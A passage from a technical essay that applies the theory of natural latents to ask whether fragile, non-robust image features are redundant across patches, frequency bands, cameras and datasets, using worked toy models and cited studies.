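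In the long run, only perfect redundancy survives resampling, so the result depends on when we stop. Wentworth's example is a stick that someone has measured n times, each time with a typical error of σ. Each round of resampling shifts the average measurement by about σ/√n. With 10,000 measurements and an error of 1 cm, the average drifts by roughly 0.1 cm in 100 rounds but by 1 cm in 10,000. The length survives if the measurements far outnumber the rounds and is lost otherwise. Wentworth addresses this by considering infinitely large systems, but leaves open how to take the limits of system size and number of rounds.

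The process also sets a low bar for redundancy. Because it resamples one part at a time, it preserves information that the remaining parts can jointly restore, as with the three slips of paper. Lang, Chan and Jenner note that information stored in just two places would survive too. They suggest resampling several parts at once to pick out information present in many parts.

Wentworth and Lorell later adapted the idea to find natural latents when we have no candidate in mind. They resample every part once, simultaneously, drawing each from its distribution given the original values of the others. If a natural latent exists over three or more parts under the strong condition, each new part keeps that latent's value but gets fresh noise. Together, the new parts are then an approximate natural latent, with errors at most a fixed multiple of the smallest possible errors. For real images, this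 requires a good model of how each patch depends on the rest.

### When two agents almost agree

The translation theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the two agents make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which the result fails when the agents' predictions differ slightly.

A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but gives a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰ to the two being unrelated. Bob is almost certain that they are unrelated, and gives the same tiny probability to copying. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how much two distributions differ, is only about 50 bits between Alice's and Bob's, which is small for a system of a million bits. Yet the whole million-bit string is a natural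 latent under Alice's distribution, while a constant, which contains no information, is a natural latent under Bob's. Each latent has an error of about a billionth of a bit under the corresponding distribution.

Several readers replied that this may be appropriate, since Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds and 50 bits of evidence can reasonably overturn someone's picture of how a system works. These readers also doubted that two learners with slightly different training data would differ in this way. A later addition to the post partly fixes the problem. If both agents construct their latents by resampling every part at once, the mismatch is bounded, though the bound grows with the number of parts.

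Two image classifiers never agree exactly on the statistics of photographs, and neither do a classifier and a person. So even if a feature passes both tests on one dataset, the theorem doesn't strictly guarantee that another learner's concepts contain it.

### Latents that contain noise

So far, redundancy has meant that a part determines the latent. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets this standard, and also mediates, a deterministic natural latent. Their earlier work used stochastic natural latents, for which one part only has to give as much information about the latent as both parts together:

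I(Λ;X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε, and the same with X₁ and X₂ exchanged.

A stochastic natural latent can contain noise unrelated to the data. For example, the temperature of a gas combined with the roll of an unrelated die is a stochastic natural latent over chunks of the gas, but not a deterministic one, because the roll can't be determined from any chunk. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in datasets, while deterministic ones give the clean translation result.

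In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (August 2025), Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that if a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most about nine times as large. Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in one step of the proof but still believed the claim. In their numerical searches over small examples, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one.

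Lorell proved the claim a year later, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026). He used language models to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The first version allowed the total error to grow by up to a factor of 1,771, and further work soon cut this to 96. The smallest factor that works is at least 1.948. Another contributor extended the result to any number of parts, under both strong and weak redundancy.

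The theorem guarantees a deterministic latent whenever a stochastic one exists, but its error bound is 96 times larger, which is too loose to help with a single feature. For a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.05 bits, it guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error below 4.8 bits, while a two-valued feature has at most 1 bit of entropy. For now, a test of image features has to measure H(Λ|Xᵢ) directly.

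### Partial information decomposition

Another way to measure redundancy starts with a target, such as the class label Y, and asks what two parts reveal about it. Partial information decomposition splits this information into four amounts:

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

Redundant information is available from either of two parts alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, two fair coins give only synergistic information about whether they match. This distinction seems well suited to images, where two patches may give the same evidence of the class or different evidence.

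We can measure only three quantities: what X₁ reveals about Y, what X₂ reveals, and what they reveal together. These give three equations for four unknowns, so the method needs a separate definition of redundancy. Lang, Chan and Jenner report that the properties researchers wanted from such a definition were incompatible, which led to many rival proposals. Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020), in *Bits and Pieces*, approach the problem through formal logic and the relations between parts and wholes. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) shows that redundancy measures based on Gács–Körner or Wyner common information can't guarantee that all four amounts are non-negative.

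Wentworth told Lang, Chan and Jenner that he was interested in redundancy relative to a target but did not find this decomposition useful. It deals with small systems, and he doubts that any definition has the properties he wants there. His theory concerns systems with very many parts, and an image with hundreds of patches is closer to that case. The decomposition could still help describe how two particular patches indicate a label, if researchers state which definition they use.

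### Checks for a candidate feature

To apply the criterion to an image feature, we have to choose the parts and round the feature's values so that its entropy is finite. The entropy must also be well above ε. A feature that is "on" in only one image in a hundred has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so with ε = 0.1 it would pass even if the patches gave no information about it.

Next, we estimate H(Λ|Xᵢ) for every patch and compare the largest value with ε. A feature that fails this test may still pass the weak test, but it could do so because of information that is available only from several patches together.

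A single feature will probably fail the further condition of mediation, because two patches of a photograph also share lighting, colour and lens blur, and no one pattern accounts for all of these. But the Redundant Information Hypothesis requires only that a natural abstraction be a function of redundant information, and a feature can meet that requirement without satisfying mediation. If the patches do have a natural latent, it determines every redundant feature, so a redundant non-robust feature would be one component of it.

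A feature can pass the redundancy test just because each patch reveals the class label. The more useful the feature is, the more important it is to test for redundancy among images of the same class. In a task with two equally common classes, suppose a feature has two equally common values, so its entropy is 1 bit. If its sign predicts the class correctly on three images in four, knowing the class leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the feature, and a patch that reveals only the class fails the test. To get below 0.1 bits, every patch would have to provide at least 0.71 bits about the feature beyond the label. If the sign is correct on 99 images in 100, knowing the class leaves only 0.08 bits, so every patch that reveals the class passes, even if the pattern itself appears in just one corner of the image.

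## Which parts of the data must share the information

The condition H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε is undefined until the parts Xᵢ are chosen. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a short introduction to the theory, treats the data as a spreadsheet in which each row is a sample and each column is a variable. The columns are the parts, fixed in advance, and two agents build separate models from the same columns. For photographs, each row would be a picture, but the columns could be pixels, patches or frequencies, and a feature that is redundant over one set of columns may not be redundant over another. Wentworth and Lorell usually describe the parts as separated in space or time, though their theorems hold for any division that both agents share.

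### Two particles and a change of coordinates

Lang, Chan and Jenner regard this dependence as a gap in the theory. In their example, two particles lie on a line, and their positions are either both positive or both negative. To put numbers on this, suppose the particles have equal mass, their midpoint is equally likely to be between 2 and 4 or between −4 and −2, and each particle is less than 1 unit from the midpoint. Either position then reveals which side of zero the pair is on. This is 1 bit of information, and it is redundant over the two positions with no error.

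A physicist might instead describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but if the distance doesn't depend on where the centre is, it gives no information about the side. The redundancy is gone, even though both descriptions contain the same information and physicists use both. Lang, Chan and Jenner add that copying or merging variables also changes what is redundant. For example, if every measurement is listed twice, removing any one entry loses no information, so everything passes the weak test.

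Wentworth replied that the local structure of the physical world strongly favours some ways of dividing it into parts over others. It makes sense to treat a small region as one part, but not to define variables that mix the states of five distant regions. An evolving creature's senses don't mix distant regions this way either. People can still describe a region's contents differently, but this doesn't matter, because a reversible change of description within one part preserves its information.

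One of the three reviewers remained sceptical. Describing many particles by their centre of mass and their displacements from it seems quite reasonable, but it mixes all of them. Mixing only neighbouring parts may not be safe either, because repeated mixing over overlapping neighbourhoods can combine parts that are far apart. Wentworth's reply relies on a judgement about which divisions are reasonable, so it doesn't help much with borderline cases.

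For photographs, the reply supports dividing the image into patches rather than frequencies, because eyes and camera sensors record light place by place, whereas each frequency combines every pixel. But dividing by frequency isn't arbitrary either. Blur and distance remove fine detail from the whole picture and leave coarse detail, so they affect some frequencies much more than others, and the theory gives special weight to information that survives at a distance.

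### A faint wave across a picture

The Fourier transform rewrites any picture as a sum of regular waves, each with its own frequency and direction. A single wave shows how much redundancy can depend on whether we divide the picture into patches or frequencies.

For example, a grey image 224 pixels on each side could consist of random noise, with a typical size of 4 steps on the 256-step brightness scale, plus a wave that repeats every 8 pixels and has a typical height of 1 step. The latent is whether the wave begins with a light or a dark stripe. Both are equally likely, so the latent's entropy is 1 bit.

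The image can also be divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Someone who knows the shape of the wave can multiply a patch by it, pixel by pixel, and add up the results. The wave's contributions add together while the noise mostly cancels, so summing over 256 pixels raises the ratio of wave to noise by a factor of √256 = 16. The wave's total is then 4 times as large as the typical noise in the sum. The sign of the sum gives the wrong answer about 3 times in 100,000, so each patch leaves less than 0.001 bits of uncertainty about the latent, which easily passes the strong test over patches.

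When the parts are frequency components, the latent fails completely. The whole wave is in one component, and the components are independent in this kind of noise, so the others give no information about the latent. Removing the component that contains the wave therefore leaves the full bit of uncertainty, and the latent fails the weak test too.

A dot, by contrast, meets the redundancy criterion when we divide the image into frequency bands but not when we divide it into patches. Suppose that one known pixel is 40 steps lighter or darker than it would otherwise be. We can tell which only from the patch that contains that pixel. But a dot contains all frequencies equally, and if we divide them into ten bands of equal size, any one band leaves less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about whether the pixel is lighter or darker.

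Real networks respond to single waves. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, added the same wave to many photographs, altering each pixel value by at most 10/255. This changed various networks' predictions for about 40% of the images. The result does not show that photographs of any particular class contain the wave.

### What a pass would mean for each division

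| Parts | What a pass would mean |
|---|---|
| Single pixels | Any one pixel reveals the feature, as with the colour of an evenly lit wall |
| Patches of one image | The information repeats from place to place, as texture or lighting often does |
| Frequency bands | Coarse detail and fine detail each reveal the feature |
| Copies at several resolutions | The feature survives in the smallest copy |
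| Views of one object | The information belongs to the object, or to something else that stayed the same |
| Large groups of images of one class | The class has a statistical property that any large sample reveals |
| Photographs from different cameras or datasets | The information doesn't depend on one device or one way of collecting pictures |

For pixels, the strong test is too strict. The faint wave covers the whole image but fails the test, because a single pixel provides on average only about 0.04 bits about it. The weak test is too lenient, because even a wave confined to one 16-by-16 corner would pass, since losing one of the corner's 256 pixels would remove little information about the wave.

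Wentworth and Lorell have looked for a condition between these extremes, such as being able to recover the latent from most random samples of 2% of the parts. This would separate the two waves. About 1,000 random pixels are enough to read the wave that covers the whole image, but the same sample would include only about five pixels from the corner, and a guess based on those would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. The condition has a loophole, because a message can be encoded so that any 2% of the parts are enough to recover it while any smaller set contains no information about it. This encoding requires each part to hold an enormous amount of information.

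Image patches are the obvious parts to try first, but a feature's failure on them is hard to interpret. In a photograph of a dog on a beach, a patch of sky doesn't show that there is a dog, so "dog" fails the strong test, and so does any fragile pattern missing from the sky. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a bicycle's colour works only for patches that show its painted parts. A fair comparison would therefore test fragile features and familiar concepts on the same patches, perhaps only those that cover the object.

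The size and spacing of the patches also matter. In a 2-by-2 patch, the faint wave would be only half as large as the noise. Neighbouring patches share edges and shadows that distant ones don't, which is one reason the theory's standard examples use well-separated chunks of gas.

Copies of an image at several resolutions aren't separate parts, because we can calculate each smaller copy from a larger one. If we can detect a feature in the smallest copy, we can detect it in all the others, so the test only checks whether the feature remains after shrinking. The faint wave doesn't remain, because shrinking the image eightfold averages each light stripe with a dark one. Frequency bands don't overlap, so they make a harder test, in which we must be able to detect the feature from fine detail alone.

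Comparing different views of an object separates the object from the incidental details of each picture only if those details vary. A dozen photographs of a mug, all taken on the same table with the same phone, share the table's grain and the camera's flaws as well as the mug's shape.

The redundancy criterion is much easier to meet when each part of the data is a group of images of one class. Wentworth and Lorell use such groups for the concept "dog". A single dog may have only three legs, but any random group of a thousand or more gives a good estimate of what dogs are generally like. The latent is then a fact about the whole class, such as how strongly a feature correlates with the label. If that correlation is 0.1, an estimate from 10,000 images is typically off by about 0.01, so two people with separate samples will get nearly the same answer.

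This is true of fragile features as well as robust ones. Almost any stable statistic of a class passes if the groups are large enough, so passing is weak evidence that a feature is a natural abstraction. Passing could still help explain why networks trained on separate sets of pictures learn similar fragile features. Each set would contain enough evidence that the feature is useful, even if the feature's value in any one picture depended on a single patch.

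Dividing the data by source can exclude patterns that come from how people collected the images. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. Radiologists had reported pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from one system and 1.2% of those from the other. Ranking the X-rays by hospital system alone would put a random case with pneumonia above a random case without it 86.1% of the time, counting ties as half. A network could exploit this difference, because other networks in the study identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources.

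A network trained on both hospitals' X-rays scored 93.1% on the same measure for new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 81.5% for X-rays from a third. To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates could cause such a gap, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in those rates. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well on new X-rays from those hospitals and from the third. When one had ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on X-rays from the two training hospitals, but not on those from the third. Signs of the hospital are useful features in the pooled data, but they fail the redundancy criterion when the data is divided by hospital. Some of these signs are visible, such as the labels that mark left and right, so they needn't be fragile.

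Whether a feature meets the criterion also depends on which datasets count as parts. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found that networks can recognise some ImageNet classes from about 5% of the frequencies in a photograph, mostly through patterns that resemble textures. These patterns also help on new datasets that largely preserve texture, but hurt performance on sketches, paintings and cartoons. A texture could therefore meet the criterion across several collections of photographs but fail it once drawings are added.

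### Camera sensor noise

Camera sensors leave an invisible pattern that comes close to passing over several divisions of a single photograph, although it reveals nothing about what the photograph shows. Small manufacturing differences make some pixels of a sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, a review of how investigators use this pattern to identify cameras, describes the recorded image as

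I = I₀(1 + K) + θ,

where I₀ is the image without noise, K is the sensor's fixed pattern and θ is all other noise.

To estimate K, an investigator takes several pictures with the camera, smooths each one and keeps what the smoothing removed. Combining these remainders strengthens the fixed pattern and cancels much of the rest. The investigator then extracts the remainder from a new photograph and checks whether it matches the pattern. Kirchner describes experiments on more than a million images from several thousand devices, in which this method traced 97.62% of the images to the right camera, with a false alarm rate of about 2 in 100,000.

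A small part of a photograph is often enough to identify the camera. To find pasted content, investigators slide a window, often 64 by 64 pixels, across the image and look for areas where the camera's pattern is missing. A window of this size has 4,096 pixels, so the pattern stands out 64 times more clearly than in a single pixel. The test is less reliable where the image content masks the pattern, and completely dark or overexposed areas don't contain it. Even so, the camera can be identified from many separate regions. It might also be identifiable from separate frequency bands, because the pattern is about equally strong at all frequencies in uncompressed photographs.

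But this applies only to the camera's identity. The pattern K isn't redundant over patches, because the flaws in one corner of a sensor are independent of those in another. An observer can identify the camera from a patch only if they already have a reference pattern for it and can work out which sensor pixels produced the patch. Lens correction and image stabilisation can prevent identification by shifting the pixels. Redundancy therefore depends on what the observer already knows as well as on how we divide the image. H(Λ|Xᵢ) can be close to zero for an observer who has the reference patterns, but without them a patch removes almost none of the uncertainty about the camera.

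The results change again if the parts are whole photographs. Photographs from the same camera share K, and a few evenly lit ones are usually enough to estimate it. K differs between cameras, so it fails the redundancy criterion when the data is divided by camera.

Other traces would still be redundant under that division. Colour filters on sensors and the blocks used in JPEG compression leave similar marks in pictures from many devices, and Kirchner recommends removing these marks from the estimated pattern to avoid false matches. The marks are redundant over a much larger set of photographs than K is, but they still carry information about how people make and store photographs rather than what the photographs show.

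### How much of the world a latent covers

These differences in reach fit Wentworth's remark that some latents are natural over much larger regions of the world than others. The typical features of cats are redundant over all cats on Earth, while the details of one cat's genome are redundant only over that cat's cells. Wentworth expects a latent that covers a larger region to be more likely to matter to any given observer. Other information can override this, such as knowing that the observer lives with that particular cat.

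On this view, features that meet the redundancy criterion can still differ in how widely they are shared. A sensor's pattern appears in the photographs from one camera, and compression marks appear in a large share of digital photographs. The texture of fur appears both in photographs of furry animals and on the animals themselves, so a creature that had never seen a photograph could learn it. A non-robust feature might be shared across any of these ranges, depending on where it comes from.

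How widely information is shared doesn't always match how important it is, however. A reader discussing this with Wentworth argued that what cats have in common may not be what matters most about them. A mouse needs to avoid the cat every time, and an investigator tracing a leaked photograph cares a great deal about one sensor. A latent's reach suggests how many observers might use it, but its importance also depends on their purposes.

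### Shared parts and agreeing models

None of these divisions involves a trained network. Redundancy over patches is a property of the images alone, so agreement between models doesn't establish it. Suppose a hundred networks all base their answers on the brightness of one corner pixel. Their answers always match, but the information is in only one place, and changing that pixel destroys it. If we treated the hundred answers as the parts, the shared answer would be redundant over them, but only because every network received the same pixel.

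Models can also differ in how well they pick up a trace that is equally available to all of them. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, studied 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They covered the central 95% of each photograph to stop the encoders recognising the subject, then trained a simple classifier to predict the camera's manufacturer from the encoder's output. Guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and more than 30% with some of them. It was right less than 20% of the time with some encoders trained on class labels, and no more than 30% with any encoder trained without labels or captions.

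All the encoders received the same narrow border of each photograph, so the differences in their results must come from the encoders themselves. The experiments suggest that encoders pick up more of these traces when their training doesn't include strong random alterations of the images. The result also falls far short of strong redundancy, because an accuracy of 30% guarantees only about 0.19 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine equally common manufacturers.

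The networks' design can also produce agreement. A convolutional layer, the main component of many image classifiers, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it turns a regular wave into a wave of the same frequency, though the height and position may change. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that in a simplified network made only of these layers, with no nonlinear steps, the input change with the greatest effect is a single wave. They suggest that convolutional structure may partly explain why the same perturbation can mislead several real networks. In that case, the networks would share a weakness that need not correspond to any useful pattern in the photographs.

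When adversarial examples transfer between models, that is evidence that the models agree, which bears on the Universality Hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the information is present in many patches. Transfer between networks trained on separate sets of images is better evidence of redundancy across groups of images, provided that the networks' shared design doesn't explain the transfer.

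## Why fragility does not settle redundancy

Fragile features can still be redundant, so whether non-robust features are redundant has to be measured. The two properties seem incompatible because redundant information is hard to erase. To hide a gear's rotation speed, someone would have to tamper with every patch of the gear, because any untouched patch can be used to work out the speed. A non-robust feature seems to be the opposite, since a change too small to see can reverse it. A simple model shows how a feature can be both fragile and redundant.

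### Ten thousand weak signals

The model comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They describe an artificial task in which one feature agrees with the label on, say, 95% of images, and many others each carry only a faint trace of it. The version here keeps only the faint ones. An image has 10,000 pixels, its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each pixel is

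xᵢ = 0.05y + zᵢ,

where zᵢ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent from pixel to pixel. The signal in each pixel is therefore one twentieth of the noise.

As with the faint wave, combining n pixels raises the ratio of signal to noise by a factor of √n, here to 0.05 × √n. This ratio determines how often the sign of their average gives the right label:

| Pixels seen | Signal divided by noise | Accuracy | Uncertainty left about the label |
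|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 52% | 0.998 bits |
| 1,000 | 1.58 | 94% | about 0.2 bits |
| 5,000 | 3.54 | 99.98% | at most 0.003 bits |
| 10,000 | 5 | 99.99997% | less than 0.00001 bits |

The label easily passes the strong redundancy test when the parts are the left and right halves of the image, but fails almost completely when they are single pixels. With an allowed error of 0.1 bits, each part needs about 1,500 pixels for the label to pass. The label still passes the weak test over single pixels, because losing one pixel out of 10,000 makes almost no difference.

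Suppose an adversary shifts every pixel against the label by 0.1, a tenth of the size of the noise. Each pixel becomes −0.05y + zᵢ, which is how pixels are distributed in images of the other class. The average over all the pixels has a usefulness of 0.98 but a robust usefulness of −0.98.

A more sophisticated classifier would do no better. To any classifier, an attacked image with the label +1 looks like an ordinary image with the label −1, so the classifier's accuracy under attack equals its normal error rate. A classifier that sees only half the image falls from 99.98% to 0.02%. Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for their original task, where a classifier can also rely on the stronger feature. If that feature is right 95% of the time, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered images has at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

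The label is therefore both fragile and redundant over halves. Spreading the same evidence over more pixels makes the label more fragile without making it less redundant over halves. With a million pixels and a signal of 0.005 in each, the accuracy from the whole image and from either half is unchanged, but a shift of only 0.01 is now enough to reverse the signal.

### The same evidence in one pixel

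Suppose instead that one pixel carries a signal of ±5 and the other 9,999 contain only noise. The signal-to-noise ratio is again 5, so a classifier that reads this pixel is exactly as accurate as one that averages the 10,000 weak signals. A shift of 0.1 raises its error rate only from about 3 in 10 million to about 5 in 10 million. But the half of the image without that pixel provides no information about the label.

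Two arrangements remain. The weak signals could fill only the left half of the image, or each half could have one strong pixel.

| Signal | Accuracy | Accuracy after a shift of 0.1 | Uncertainty left by the less informative half | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 in every pixel | over 99.9999% | under 0.0001% | at most 0.003 bits | Fragile and redundant |
| ±0.05 in every pixel of the left half | 99.98% | 0.02% | 1 bit | Fragile and not redundant |
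| ±5 in one pixel of each half | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | less than 0.00001 bits | Robust and redundant |
| ±5 in one pixel | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 1 bit | Robust and not redundant |

These judgments of fragility assume a limit on how far the adversary can change each pixel. In their main experiments, Ilyas and colleagues instead limited the overall length of the perturbation, and by that measure the first and last rows of the table are equally fragile. Shifting 10,000 pixels by 0.1 each makes a perturbation of length √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10, and so does moving one pixel from 5 to −5. The two features have the same usefulness, and the same robust usefulness for every ε, but only one is redundant over halves. A feature's robust usefulness therefore doesn't determine whether it is redundant.

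In the first row, single pixels fail the redundancy test only because of the noise. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example without noise. It uses small square images, for instance 5 by 5 pixels. Images in one class contain a vertical line, and every pixel is raised by a small amount *a*. Images in the other class contain a horizontal line, and every pixel is lowered by *a*. With *a* = 0.02, background pixels are 0.02 in the first class and −0.02 in the second, while line pixels are 1.02 in the first and 0.98 in the second. Any single pixel is therefore enough to identify the class with certainty.

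A classifier that adds up all the pixels is always right on these images, but lowering or raising every pixel by just 0.02 can bring it to its decision boundary. An adversary has to alter the line visibly to fool a classifier that uses the line's direction. Fawzi and colleagues treat robustness as a measure of a concept's strength, and by that measure direction is much stronger than total brightness. Redundancy over single pixels ranks brightness above direction. Without the added brightness, a single pixel gives no information about direction, because a vertical line and a horizontal line are equally likely to pass through it.

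Tsipras and colleagues point out that the signal in the line images is tiny but perfectly correlated with the label, whereas each signal in their own model is only weakly correlated with it. Fragility depends on how large the signal is compared with the permitted change, while how much one part reveals depends on how large the signal is compared with the noise in that part. The line images have a small signal and no noise, so they are fragile and as redundant as possible.

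### Losing a few parts and shifting all of them

Resampling replaces one part of the image at a time, so it tests for the loss of information from a part. Inferring that a feature is not redundant because it is fragile treats an attack as if it were that kind of loss.

In the image with 10,000 weak signals, the pixels add up to about +500 or −500, depending on the label, with a typical variation of 100. Suppose we discard one pixel and draw a new value for it based on the other 9,999. Those pixels leave almost no doubt about the label, so the new value is again 0.05y plus fresh noise, and the total typically changes by about 1.4. After 10,000 such replacements, most of the original values are gone, but the total still almost certainly has the right sign.

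In the image with one strong pixel, the other pixels carry no information about the discarded value, so its replacement is equally likely to be near 5 or near −5. Half the time, the image then indicates the wrong label, and further resampling can't correct it.

The attack, by contrast, moves each pixel by only 0.1, but every shift is against the label, so the total changes by 1,000. Shifts in random directions would typically change it by 10. Training on random changes also does little to prepare a network for directed ones. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits with random noise that raised or lowered each pixel by a fixed amount. It still got 86.2% of adversarial examples wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

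Redundancy guarantees that the label can be recovered from the pixels an attack leaves unchanged. Suppose the adversary can change only 200 pixels, but can set each of them to 4 against the label. This would lower a total of 500 to about −310, so the average would give the wrong label, whereas resampling the same pixels would change the total by only about 20. Someone who knew which 200 pixels to ignore could still identify the label almost every time from the other 9,800. The guarantee doesn't help when the adversary shifts every pixel, because no unchanged pixels remain.

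Resampling also draws every new value from the natural distribution, so images and labels occur together in their natural proportions. The attack can pair an image with a label it rarely has naturally. An image with a total near −500 is ordinary, for example, but it almost never comes with the label +1. In the line images, the attack can also produce images that never occur naturally in either class, such as a vertical line on a background of −0.02. Fawzi and colleagues' definition of robustness explicitly allows such images.

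The redundancy criterion concerns only the natural distribution, since H(Λ|Xᵢ) is averaged over images as they normally occur. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* makes the same point with flowers. Among tulips and sunflowers, colour is a good guide to species, but if someone painted every tulip blue, that rule would fail and a new one would be needed. The possibility of painting tulips doesn't make colour less informative in an unpainted field. Likewise, the possibility of shifting every pixel doesn't change how informative each half of an unaltered image is about Λ.

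All this follows from direct calculation in one model, and general theorems about resampling have been harder to prove. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that a latent nearly redundant over two variables stays nearly redundant when it is redrawn using only one of them, but Harwood and Gillen found a flaw in this proof about stochastic latents. A later counterexample showed that the error can grow by any factor. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* gives a proof using a different measure of error.

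### Sharing a label and sharing a pattern

So far, the latent has been the label. But a non-robust feature is a pattern in the pixels, and that pattern may not be redundant even if the label is.

The average of the left half of the image and the average of the right half are each 0.05y plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Across all images, the two averages have a correlation of about 0.93 because both depend on the label y. Among images with the same label, their correlation is zero, because y is constant and the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other.

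The flowers in *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* again provide a parallel. In the field it describes, sunflowers are tall and yellow and tulips are short and red. Height and colour are strongly correlated across the field, but not within either species. Both carry information about the species, but height itself is not present in the colour.

In the pixel model, the halves share at least 0.994 bits, all of it about the label. Since the label is an exact mediator, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that any latent redundant over the halves with an error of 0.1 bits contains at most 0.2 bits beyond the label.

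The exact value of the feature fails the redundancy test. If we average the whole image and round to the nearest 0.01, the rounded value has about 3.1 bits of entropy, of which 1 bit is the sign and the rest is noise. One half of the image gives the sign almost perfectly but leaves about 1.7 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value.

That half does provide about 0.4 bits beyond the sign, but only because the average includes its own pixels. Within a class, the average of one half still has a correlation of about 0.71 with the average of the whole image, although the two halves share only the label. A careless test could mistake this correlation for redundancy. Researchers can avoid this by computing the feature from one half and trying to predict it from the other half.

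Resampling also separates the label from the pattern. If we discard the left half of the image and draw a new one given the right half, the new half almost always indicates the same label. Within a class, though, the new half's average is unrelated to the old half's.

The shared latent in this model is therefore the label, and the faint pattern is more evidence for it. A network that averages pixels and a person who looks at shapes could both arrive at "dog". Only the network's method would be fragile, but the concept shared by the parts of the image would still be the familiar one. If a fragile feature passes the redundancy test only in this way, it gives no reason to think that networks have learned an abstraction that people lack.

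### Within-class redundancy

For a fragile feature to count as an abstraction of its own, separate parts of the image must share information about it that the label doesn't already provide. Within-class redundancy is this extra shared information. For two parts, the total amount available is

I(X₁;X₂ | Y),

the information that each part gives about the other for someone who already knows the label Y. It is zero in all four arrangements in the table above, including the two that are redundant over halves.

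A small change to the model makes it positive. Suppose the pattern comes in a faint version, with a signal of 0.05 in every pixel, and a strong version, with 0.15. The two are equally common in both classes, so the strength carries 1 bit of information beyond the label. The average pixel value in either half is close to 0.05 or 0.15 for one class and −0.05 or −0.15 for the other. Someone who knows the label and sees one half can tell the strong version from the faint one with 99.98% accuracy, which leaves at most 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the strength.

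Within each class, the averages of the two halves now correlate at about 0.93, the same as the correlation that the label alone produced across all images before. The feature is still fragile, because an adversary who shifts every pixel by 0.2 against the label turns the faint version of each class into the strong version of the other, and the strong version of each into the faint version of the other. The usefulness of the overall average then falls from 0.89 to −0.89. So a pattern can be fragile even when any large part of the image gives information about it beyond the label.

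The strength of a pattern in a real image would probably vary continuously, so its redundancy could only be approximate. The two halves could still share substantial information. For example, if the strength followed a normal distribution within each class with a standard deviation of 0.05, they would share about 1.4 bits beyond the label.

Testing within each class doesn't require the parts to be more accurate. According to *A Robust Natural Latent over a Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, the redundancy error over a mixture of distributions is at least the weighted average of the errors within the component distributions. A feature with an error of 0.1 bits over all images therefore has an average error of at most 0.1 bits within the classes. The test does add the requirement that the feature still varies among images of the same class. Once we know the class, the label has no entropy, but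 the strength of the pattern still has 1 bit, and each half has to provide nearly all of it.

The result also depends on how detailed the labels are. Different patches of a photograph labelled "dog" may all contain evidence of the breed. A fragile pattern that differs between poodles and terriers could then show within-class redundancy when the label is "dog" and lose it when the label is the breed. The pattern would again be further evidence of a concept people already have. Lighting, focus and the camera could have the same effect, because they also vary among pictures of dogs and leave traces across the whole image. Within-class redundancy is necessary for a fragile feature to be a separate abstraction, but researchers who find it still have to check whether a familiar property missing from the labels explains it.

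## Four accounts of fragile features and what each predicts

Researchers disagree about what fragile features are, and their accounts lead to different predictions about redundancy, meaning whether separate parts of a photograph share information about a feature. Fragile features could be weak signals spread over many patches, small fragments of patterns that people recognise, or side effects of how someone collected the images. Some may be faults in a network that correspond to nothing in the photographs. Several of these accounts could be right at once, because a network can have more than one kind of weakness.

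### Weak signals in many patches

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, give the most exact version of this account. They divide an image into patches, each of which is a list of d numbers. Every class y has a robust pattern u and a fragile pattern v. Each patch contains one of the two, plus random noise ξ:

patch = αu + ξ, or patch = βv + ξ.

The patterns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Li and Li assume that the robust pattern is much stronger than the fragile one (α is much larger than β) but appears in far fewer patches. They set β to about the total size of the noise in a patch, so a fragile patch looks like noise to a person. An attack of about that size can swap one class's fragile pattern for another's, but it can't erase the robust pattern.

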